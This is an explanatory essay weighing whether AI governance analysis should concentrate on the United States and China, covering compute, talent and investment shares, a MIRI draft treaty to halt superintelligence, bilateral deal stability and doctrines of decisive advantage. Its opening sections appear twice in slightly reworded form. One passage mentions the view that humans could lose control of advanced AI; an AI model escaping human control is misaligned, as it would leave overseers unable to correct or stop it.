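# Should AI governance analysis concentrate on the United States and China?

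## What the question is, and how concentrated frontier AI is

AI governance means the laws, official policies and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the field that studies them. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Many analysts therefore expect these two governments to set the main rules and give them most of their attention (a two-country focus). Others treat American law, politics and companies as the whole problem, or as the default case (a US-only focus). If two governments can decide most of what happens in advanced AI, does an analyst lose anything by studying only them, or only the American one?

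### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for focusing on the United States and China tend to conflate claims about who sets the rules, who ought to set them, and where one more hour of analysis does the most good. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a lawyer in Nairobi can consistently believe that Washington decides how companies train frontier models and that this is unjust.

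The difference between the first claim and the third is easier to miss, so an invented example may help. Suppose that decisions in Washington and Beijing account for 90 per cent of how advanced AI turns out, and decisions everywhere else account for 10 per cent. Suppose also that 900 analysts study the two capitals and 10 study everywhere else. If the value of one more analyst is proportional to a topic's share of influence divided by the number of analysts already on it, another analyst on the two capitals adds 0.9/900, or 0.001. Another analyst on other places adds 0.1/10, or 0.01. That is ten times as much, so the next analyst should work on other places even though the two capitals have most of the influence.

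Different numbers reverse the result. If the rest of the world has only half of one per cent of the influence, the newcomer there adds 0.0005 and should go to Washington or Beijing instead. The formula also leaves out whether anybody acts on the analysis. A small ministry that reads every memo may be easier to influence than the White House, though it may have less power to act on what it reads. A figure for American and Chinese dominance is therefore not enough to decide where to direct effort, which also depends on how much influence lies outside the two capitals, how crowded each topic is and how willing officials are to listen.

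Conversely, a government that does not set the rules may still be the best one to study if it has the power to set them, because a decision to use that power would matter so much.

### Where a state can act

A state can act on the inputs to a model, on its training, or on its use, and different states have power at each of these points.

The inputs are chips, energy and talent. Analysts call the chips and data centres "compute". American firms design most of the chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon for much of the remainder, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, and two of the three leading makers of the fast memory that the chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.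 Europe and Japan supply lithography systems (the machines that print circuits), optics, wafers and materials, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Some of these steps are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that one of them can hold up the other steps. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and several European countries therefore have inputs they could withhold, as those of the United States and China do. Energy and talent give still more governments a role, since any government with spare electricity can bid for a data centre, and any government can make it easier or harder for researchers to come and stay.

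Far fewer countries train frontier models than use them. Training determines most of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits the result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate this material, which may then appear in any country the model reaches. Governments that want to affect the developer's choices need development rules, which are duties on those who train a model, such as risk assessment and testing before release. A government can enforce these rules most directly when the developer is based in its country.

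Which countries host a frontier AI developer depends on the threshold used. Schwab and colleagues count a country as a host only if a developer headquartered there has trained a model at the scale that California's Senate Bill 53 treats as frontier, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They rely on outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold.

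The European Union tries to regulate AI developers beyond its borders. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, including foreign companies that want to sell in the EU. The Act uses this term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. EU rules can also spread abroad through the Brussels effect, either because firms apply them worldwide (de facto) or because other states copy them (de jure). Few other jurisdictions have tried to reach foreign developers with binding law. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

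Every state has some power over how AI is used within its borders. A government can set deployment rules, which are duties on those who sell, run or use a model in its country. It can write these rules for hospitals, banks or its own ministries, wherever the model came from. It can also refuse a model altogether. How much it loses by refusing depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Those alternatives include open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them.

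"Middle powers" is the usual name for states that rank below the United States and China but above the rest. Authors disagree about which states qualify, and older writing on international relations never settled on a definition. Some writers on AI use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They instead use the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy models. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, names the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, which hope for an advantage in some part of the supply chain.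 Brookings concentrates on Europe, Japan and South Korea because it proposes pooling industrial strength.

Each list suits its author's purpose, and I doubt that one list could suit them all.

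## What the question is, and how concentrated frontier AI is

AI governance means the laws, official policies and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the study of them. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Many analysts therefore give most of their attention to those two governments, which they expect to set the main rules (a two-country focus). Others treat American law, politics and companies as the whole problem, or as the default case (a US-only focus). The question is whether an analyst loses anything by studying only the two governments, or only the American one, if the two can decide most of what happens in advanced AI.

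### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for focusing on the United States and China tend to shift between claims about who sets the rules, who ought to set them, and where another hour of analysis does the most good. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A lawyer in Nairobi can consistently believe that Washington decides how companies train frontier models and that this is unjust.

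The difference between the first claim and the third is easier to miss, so an invented example may help. Suppose decisions in Washington and Beijing account for 90 per cent of how advanced AI turns out, and decisions in the rest of the world account for 10 per cent. Suppose also that 900 analysts work on the two capitals and 10 on the rest of the world, and that a new analyst adds value in proportion to a topic's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. One more analyst then adds 0.9/900, or 0.001, by working on the two capitals, and 0.1/10, or 0.01, by working on the rest of the world, which is ten times as much. In this example, the next analyst should work on the rest of the world even though the two capitals account for most of the outcome.

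The result reverses if the rest of the world accounts for only 0.5 per cent, because a newcomer there then adds 0.0005 and should work on the United States or China instead. The formula also leaves out whether anybody acts on the analysis. A small ministry that reads every memo may be easier to persuade than the White House, though it may have less power to act on what it reads. So the advice about effort depends on how much influence lies outside the two countries, how crowded each topic is and how much officials will listen, which a figure for American and Chinese dominance cannot settle by itself.

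A government that has the power to set rules but doesn't use it may still be the best one to study, because a decision to use that power would matter so much.

### Where a state can act

A state can act on a model's inputs, training, or use, and different states have power over each.

The inputs to frontier AI are chips, energy and talent. Analysts call the chips and data centres "compute". American firms design most of the chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon for much of the remainder, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip, and two of the three leading makers of the fast memory these chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Europe and Japan supply lithography systems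 (the machines that print circuits), optics, wafers and materials, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Some of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that they have so few suppliers that one can hold up the rest of the chain. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and several European countries can therefore withhold inputs, as those of the United States and China can. Still more governments can influence the supply of energy and talent, since any with spare electricity can bid for a data centre, and any can make it easier or harder for researchers to come and stay.

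Far fewer states can influence how a model is trained. Training determines most of what the model can do, and every product built on the model inherits the result. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate it, but the material may appear in any country where the model is available. Governments that want to influence the developer's choices need development rules, which require those who train a model to take steps such as assessing risks and testing the model before release. A government can enforce these rules most directly when the developer is based in its country.

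Which countries host a frontier AI developer depends on the threshold used. Schwab and colleagues count a country as a host only if a developer headquartered there has trained a model at the scale that California's Senate Bill 53 treats as frontier, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They rely on outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general models but fall below the threshold.

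The European Union tries to regulate AI developers based elsewhere. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It also applies to foreign companies that want to sell in the EU. EU rules can spread abroad through the Brussels effect, either because firms apply them worldwide (de facto) or because other states copy them (de jure). Few other jurisdictions have tried to regulate foreign developers through binding law. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, none outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

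Every state has some power over how AI is used within its borders. Its government can set deployment rules, which are duties on those who sell, run or use a model in the country, for hospitals, banks or its own ministries, wherever the model came from. It can also refuse a model altogether. The loss from refusing depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Those alternatives include open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them.

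"Middle power" is the usual name for a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, supplier or rule-maker. Scholars of international relations never agreed on a definition, and writers on AI include different countries, mainly because they use the category for different purposes. Some use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, names the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, which hope for an advantage in some part of the supply chain. Brookings concentrates on Europe, Japan and South Korea because it proposes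 pooling industrial strength.

The Global Majority is a different group, made up of the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live. Brazil and Kenya can belong to both groups, but most Global Majority countries have little weight in AI by any of these tests.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Stanford HAI counts models and money. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates where the world's AI chips are, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang tracked where leading researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares.

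| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 9, of which South Korea 5 | Stanford HAI |
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 24%, some of it American | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | about $46bn, of which Europe $20.9bn | Stanford HAI |
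| Top researchers by workplace, 2025 group | 34.2% | 40.6% | 25.2% | The Information |

The ranking depends on the measure. The United States is far ahead in private investment, with Europe ahead of China, but China has the most researchers.

The model count is the least reliable of these measures. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a complete count. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries is counted for both. The totals also change as Epoch AI adds models. Brookings, drawing on South Korea's science ministry, gives 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea in the same year. A notable model is also not necessarily a frontier model. Brookings judges that Korean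 models do not match the best American and Chinese ones, so the count probably makes the frontier look more widely shared than it is. Concentration by company matters here as much as concentration by country. OpenAI released 19 of the year's 95 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

Compute is harder to dismiss, but its two rows cover different things, location and ownership. Location affects which government can send an inspector to a data centre, and ownership affects which government can pressure a company's head office. The American figures nearly match, but this is something of a coincidence, since the five owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) also build abroad, and other firms hold chips in the United States.

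Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, would account for most of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent for China if Epoch AI's median estimate is right. It puts the number smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", with a median of 660,000, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median is nearly 4 per cent of the world total of about 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports. Neither the ownership figure nor the smuggling estimate covers computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit. China's usable share is therefore higher than its owned share, by an unknown amount.

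Older figures still circulate, such as Segal's from May 2025, which give the United States 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the performance of AI chip clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data through July 2025, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

None of these shares measures the training of frontier models. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI points out, and most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A simple count of data centres is an even worse measure, because a small facility counts as much as a giant one. By Stanford HAI's count, China would rank fourth with 449, behind the United States with 5,427, Germany with 529 and the United Kingdom with 523.

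The investment row needs the largest correction. It covers only private financing deals, such as venture capital, so it omits Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-run investment funds with both financial and strategic aims. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of under $8 billion a year. Even three times that average, added to the $12.4 billion in private investment, would bring China to about $35 billion, which is more than Europe's private total but roughly an eighth of the American one. State money therefore changes China's position relative to Europe far more than its position relative to the United States, unless recent spending has been well above the 2000–2023 average. It may have been, since China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies in March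 2025.

The row also omits what large companies spend from their own funds. Brookings expects capital spending by the five big American owners of compute to exceed $700 billion in 2026, about twice global private AI investment in 2025. Some of the private investment goes to firms that build products on other companies' models rather than to frontier developers. Single deals can also raise the total substantially, as OpenAI's $40 billion round did in 2025.

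Ma and Yang's figures for researchers are based on papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, they tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors from 2025 and recorded where each worked the following year. The two countries' combined share has hardly changed since 2022, rising from 73.5 to 74.8 per cent, but China has overtaken the United States. China's share rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022, while the United States' share fell from 46.4 per cent. Some of that shift could reflect coverage, since the study tracked about a third of the authors in 2022 and two-fifths in 2025, and included only people with structured online profiles.

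Where these researchers studied affects who can influence the supply of talent. Of those working in China, 97 per cent took their first degree there. Only 34 per cent of those working in the United States took theirs in the US, so the country depends on visas and foreign universities for much of its talent. Of the 411 researchers in the group who took their first degree in India, only a tenth work there.

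Conference papers are also an uncertain guide to who builds frontier models. Frontier companies now withhold training code and other basic details of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI. Researchers whose employers keep their work secret may never appear as authors. Stanford HAI's own table of AI authors and inventors uses data that leave out China, so it ranks India second to the United States and Germany third.

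## The case for concentrating on Washington and Beijing

Many people who favour a two-country focus are thinking about AI far more powerful than today's, especially superintelligence, which would be substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They think it could arrive soon and go very badly, so they look for the governments that could slow it down. They make five arguments, which concern jurisdiction over developers, vetoes over international rules, the ease of a deal between two parties, the shortage of time, and the possibility that one country gains overwhelming power.

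Two proposals rely on most of these arguments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They believe that nobody yet knows how to give such a system human values. The other proposal is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both proposals recommend what governments should do, not what analysts should study, so anyone who uses them to justify a two-country focus in analysis needs a separate argument for it.

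### Jurisdiction

The government of the country where a developer has its headquarters can license the company, inspect it and order it to stop a training run, which other governments mostly can't do. A minister in Ottawa who objects to a training run in California can complain or threaten to ban the finished model in Canada, but has no legal way to stop the training.

The MIRI draft and Plan A both rely on national governments to enforce the rules within their own borders. Under the MIRI draft, an international body coordinates and checks, but each government has to ban the prohibited training on its own territory, find the chips there and penalise people who do banned research. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation, and point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission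 already stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the country. Plan A has no global regulator either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes that each country regulate its own companies while everyone can verify what the others are doing, according to an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

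The argument assumes that a developer's headquarters, staff and chips are all in one country, but they can be in different ones. Scher and colleagues worded their research ban to cover a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. Any of those three governments could interrupt the work, and the one hosting the chips could probably do it fastest, by cutting the power. This case is realistic because the big American chip owners also build data centres abroad.

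The case also depends on the home government being able to control the company. Segal thinks AI firms and the American state have not yet reached a predictable balance of power. The leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and they could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government rules. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. No other government could have punished Anthropic in quite that way, which supports the jurisdiction argument, but the Pentagon also needed Claude.

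### Who can block an international rule

If either Washington or Beijing refuses an international rule, the rule won't bind the developers that matter most, and the other government will have a reason to refuse too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause. A government that expects its rival to catch up has little reason to restrain its companies alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found this reasoning in both capitals. Senior American legislators from both parties opposed prominent safety proposals, at times because they feared losing ground to China. The Chinese government backed away from stricter safety proposals amid discussion of whether failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

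So an agreement to restrain frontier AI needs both governments, but Scher and colleagues argue that the two are not enough. They expect that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would undermine a US–China agreement, probably within a couple of years, and conclude that a halt "must extend to all countries".

Some of those other countries have something close to a veto too. The MIRI draft provides for tracking new chips from the factory onwards, which is practical only because the supply chain has chokepoints, several of them in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe. ASML in the Netherlands, for example, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If the Dutch government refused to let monitors in, the United States and China would have to coerce it or accept a gap in the tracking. The veto argument therefore applies to more than two governments.

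A defender of the two-country focus can reply that other countries will follow the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. This seems plausible for a small state that imports all its chips. Scher and colleagues are less sure about stronger states. They write that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Russia, Britain and France, and other countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if it serves their interests.

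The precedent Scher and colleagues use most is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, withdrew and acquired them too. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built by an outsider to be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their standard an AI treaty with the same record would fail. Anyone who wants their agreement to work therefore has good reason to study the likely holdouts, which by definition do not include the United States or China.

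### What MIRI's draft asks of everyone else

The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold for frontier models in California's Senate Bill 53, so it could apply to developers in countries that have no frontier developer by that standard.

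An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree. Other parties may recommend changes, but the Council can ignore them. They may join its discussions if invited. The Council can admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI development may get a seat.

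Any state may join the agreement, and the aim is for as many as possible to do so. But the agreement limits the number of governments that have to approve a change, because the rules will probably need to change often. On past trends, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If the legal limit stayed the same for two years, a training run at that limit could produce a model that had previously needed nine times as much computation. The thresholds might never keep up if dozens of governments had to agree to each change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it.

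Everybody else takes on heavy duties. Within 120 days, each party has to find every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025), move it into a declared facility and hand over a register of these clusters. It then has to accept continuous on-site monitoring, get permission for each chip transfer, and ban research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A training run in the monitored range needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need the consent of two foreign governments, and Brazil's own government would have no vote on whether to keep that rule.

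By default, states that stay out of the agreement get no chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them tries to build superintelligence anyway, the draft allows parties to sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to the same measures.

The United States and China don't face quite the same constraints as other states. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose independent checks the draft supports. Taiwan poses a different problem, because the tracking has to cover its chip factories but its diplomatic status complicates signing treaties. Scher and colleagues would copy the nuclear arrangement,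 in which Taiwan considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party and accepts international inspectors through an agreement with the United States.

They concede that the political will for all this doesn't exist. One possible route they describe starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, with other countries joining as the commitments become firmer. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A would also begin with the United States and China but ultimately include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's aims.

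### Two parties or many

Two governments have one relationship to manage, while ten have 45. If one of two parties to a deal cheats, the other knows who did it and has every reason to respond, whereas in a large group each member may hope that somebody else will take on the burden of punishing the cheat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane's 1985 work for the general finding that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about companies, proposing that international governance focus on the 5 to 10 biggest, on the assumption that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power.

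Gan models a deal between only two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, in which both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each gains from the lower risk of catastrophe, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Neither gains from cheating if the other discovers it early enough to restart its own programme, so both spend money on monitoring. The deal can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

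But chips keep accumulating during the pause, and in Gan's example each side's computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stayed paused. After two years it would need less than six. The leader would then have much less time to notice and respond, which makes adequate monitoring more expensive. By month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out a deal from the first day, and halving it extends the deal only to month 31.8, while the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

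These figures come from what Gan makes clear is an illustrative scenario, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the effects is more informative. Even when a deal is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by stopping alone. Closely matched rivals also find it harder to cooperate. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Having only two countries involved makes cooperation easier, but this advantage shrinks as China gets closer to the American frontier.

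Verification is a bigger gap in the small-numbers argument. Baker and colleagues warn that states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance, so the argument depends on two rivals being able to inspect each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what response to a violation would deter further ones. Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out the danger of opening sensitive sites to a rival, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave in 2020 as the reason arms control is rare.

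A two-party deal might even need other countries' help to work. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could build new data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Mongolia and Canada would presumably want a say in this arrangement. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option.

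### Time

If the decisive developments are only a few years away, slow work on shared norms will finish too late, and only governments that can act immediately are worth an analyst's attention. The premise has serious supporters. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier labs think superintelligence could come within three to five years if current trends hold, but adds that it "is not a given" and that other researchers are more sceptical.

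Even on short timelines, the argument depends on bilateral diplomacy being fast, and its record is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991, and it entered into force only in 1994, about twelve years after talks began. Similar talks that began now and moved at the same pace would finish after all of the dates above. Fear of superintelligence might speed up bilateral talks, but it would also speed up talks among a dozen countries.

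Short timelines may also be a reason to study other countries sooner. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for when leaders decide to act, and they list finding out where the world's AI chips are among the things to do today. If Washington and Beijing did reach a deal, analysts would need to know within months which Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese laws allow monitoring in factories, and they couldn't work that out in the week after a summit.

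The third country's progress also matters more the longer a pause has to last. It hardly matters over six months, but it matters a great deal over several decades, which the MIRI team thinks may be necessary.

### Decisive advantage

The boldest argument for a narrow focus is that other states' policies will eventually stop mattering. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying view the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI systems to take over most or all AI research. Better systems would then do better research, so progress would compound and even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader would turn its AI to military use, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. It could then easily neutralise its rivals and shut down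 their AI programmes by threat or force. Proponents call this position a decisive strategic advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if progress speeds up sharply enough. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written more cautiously that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. If they are right, the leading country could override an AI law passed in Germany or Kenya.

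Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give good reasons for considering it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to less than disastrous levels, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. It would have to do this against each of several nuclear-armed states.

Much also depends on whether the leader's knowledge spreads to followers. The dominance doctrine assumes that the gap grows without limit, while Gan assumes that a follower learns from the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress this way. Neither assumption is a measurement. If the leader could keep its methods secret while its AI improved them, the dominance doctrine would look much stronger.

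Amadori and colleagues describe two rivals to the dominance doctrine. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the military balance, so ordinary national policy on jobs, wealth and deception would still matter. People who hold the extinction doctrine agree with supporters of the dominance doctrine about the speed and power of AI, but expect humans to lose control of it. No country wins in that case, and a reckless project anywhere endangers everyone. Scher and colleagues take this view, which is why their treaty has to reach every country. Someone who wants to concentrate on Washington and Beijing therefore can't rely fully on both the MIRI draft and the dominance doctrine, because other states are a mortal danger in the first and irrelevant in the second.

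In the invented example from the introduction, a decisive advantage that reduced the rest of the world's influence to nothing would have to be more than about 89 per cent likely before one more analyst added more by working on the two capitals than on the rest of the world. The example gave the rest of the world 10 per cent of the influence and 10 analysts, and the capitals 90 per cent and 900 analysts. If the chance of such an advantage is 30 per cent, the rest of the world's expected share falls to 7 per cent, and one more analyst there still adds nearly seven times as much as one more on the capitals. Someone who expects a decisive advantage could fairly object that the futures with one matter more than the others and so deserve extra weight, but then the conclusion depends on that weight as well as on the forecast.

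The doctrine's supporters also consider other countries. Some hope that a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States will stay ahead and then offer China and others a settlement, a plan that needs allies at least until one side has won.

### When fear of an advantage is enough

A government could act on the belief that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, even if no such advantage were possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an American company develops AI that can automate almost all remote work. China's government fears what comes next and threatens war, and the United States accepts an agreement under which most of the monitoring applies to American chips.

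To help prevent that kind of confrontation, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Promises would probably not be enough if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. A rival that is unsure about either the advantage or the intent needs less reassurance, so restraint may be easier to demonstrate than it first appears.

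They give three answers to the objection that their paper focuses too much on the US government. The government might buy powerful AI from companies that remain independent, as it has begun to do through military awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It might also become more closely involved with those companies. And adversaries might believe the government and the companies are closely linked even when they aren't, as Chinese military researchers did when they treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

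All three answers concern companies. They explain why someone worried about private developers should still study the government, but not why it should be the American government rather than any other. The paper's introduction comes closer to a reason, arguing that the United States has several advantages in AI development and might acquire powerful AI well before anyone else. That is a sensible reason for a paper about American promises to focus on America, but it doesn't extend to AI governance in general.

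Other countries also help make the promises believable. One method Patell and Guest discuss is a public commitment, which works because foreign governments and American voters can punish a president who breaks it. They are unsure whether voters would object to a broken promise that seemed to benefit the United States. If they didn't, the commitment would depend more on foreign governments. An analyst judging whether it would hold would need to know what Tokyo, Delhi and Brussels would do if Washington broke it.

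## Whether to study the United States alone or both countries

Most of the arguments for concentrating on the United States and China are also arguments against studying only one of them, since a deal needs both governments and either can block a rule. The argument from decisive advantage is a partial exception, because someone who was sure that the United States would gain such an advantage might reasonably ignore China. But nobody could be sure of that without knowing how far behind Chinese developers are.

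### The case for studying only the United States

The best argument for studying only the United States is that an analyst's effort has the most effect there. Most of the leading developers and most AI compute are in the United States, so an American rule applies to more frontier AI development than a Chinese one.

American politics is also open to outsiders. An analyst with no official position can testify to Congress, brief a senator's staff or take a job in the government. The export controls on AI chips show how much influence an outside idea can have. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, was an early promoter of the idea that chokepoints could slow China's AI. Several of its former staff then drove the policy from inside the White House and the Commerce Department.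 The essay argues that the controls were a mistake, so it is unlikely to flatter CSET, but it may exaggerate the influence of the people it blames.

Foreigners have fewer ways to influence Beijing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, asks for public comment on draft rules, as it did for its generative AI rules in April 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). But the CAC is unlikely to hire staff from a foreign think tank.

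American sources are also easier to read and check. The laws, court rulings and hearing transcripts are public and in English, and so are many of the documents the companies publish about their models.

These are good reasons to advise American officials, but weaker reasons to study only the United States, because those officials often need advice about China. CSET's influence, for example, came from an idea about how to slow Chinese developers.

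### American policy depends on claims about China

The United States introduced sweeping controls on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Supporters cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, and the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers that model weapons. The Cairo Review essay argues in reply that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. It also argues that no Chinese firm with military links would send sensitive data to a data centre abroad.

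An analyst who follows only American politics can report this disagreement but can't judge it, because judging it requires some knowledge of who DeepSeek's customers are and where the Chinese armed forces get their computing power.

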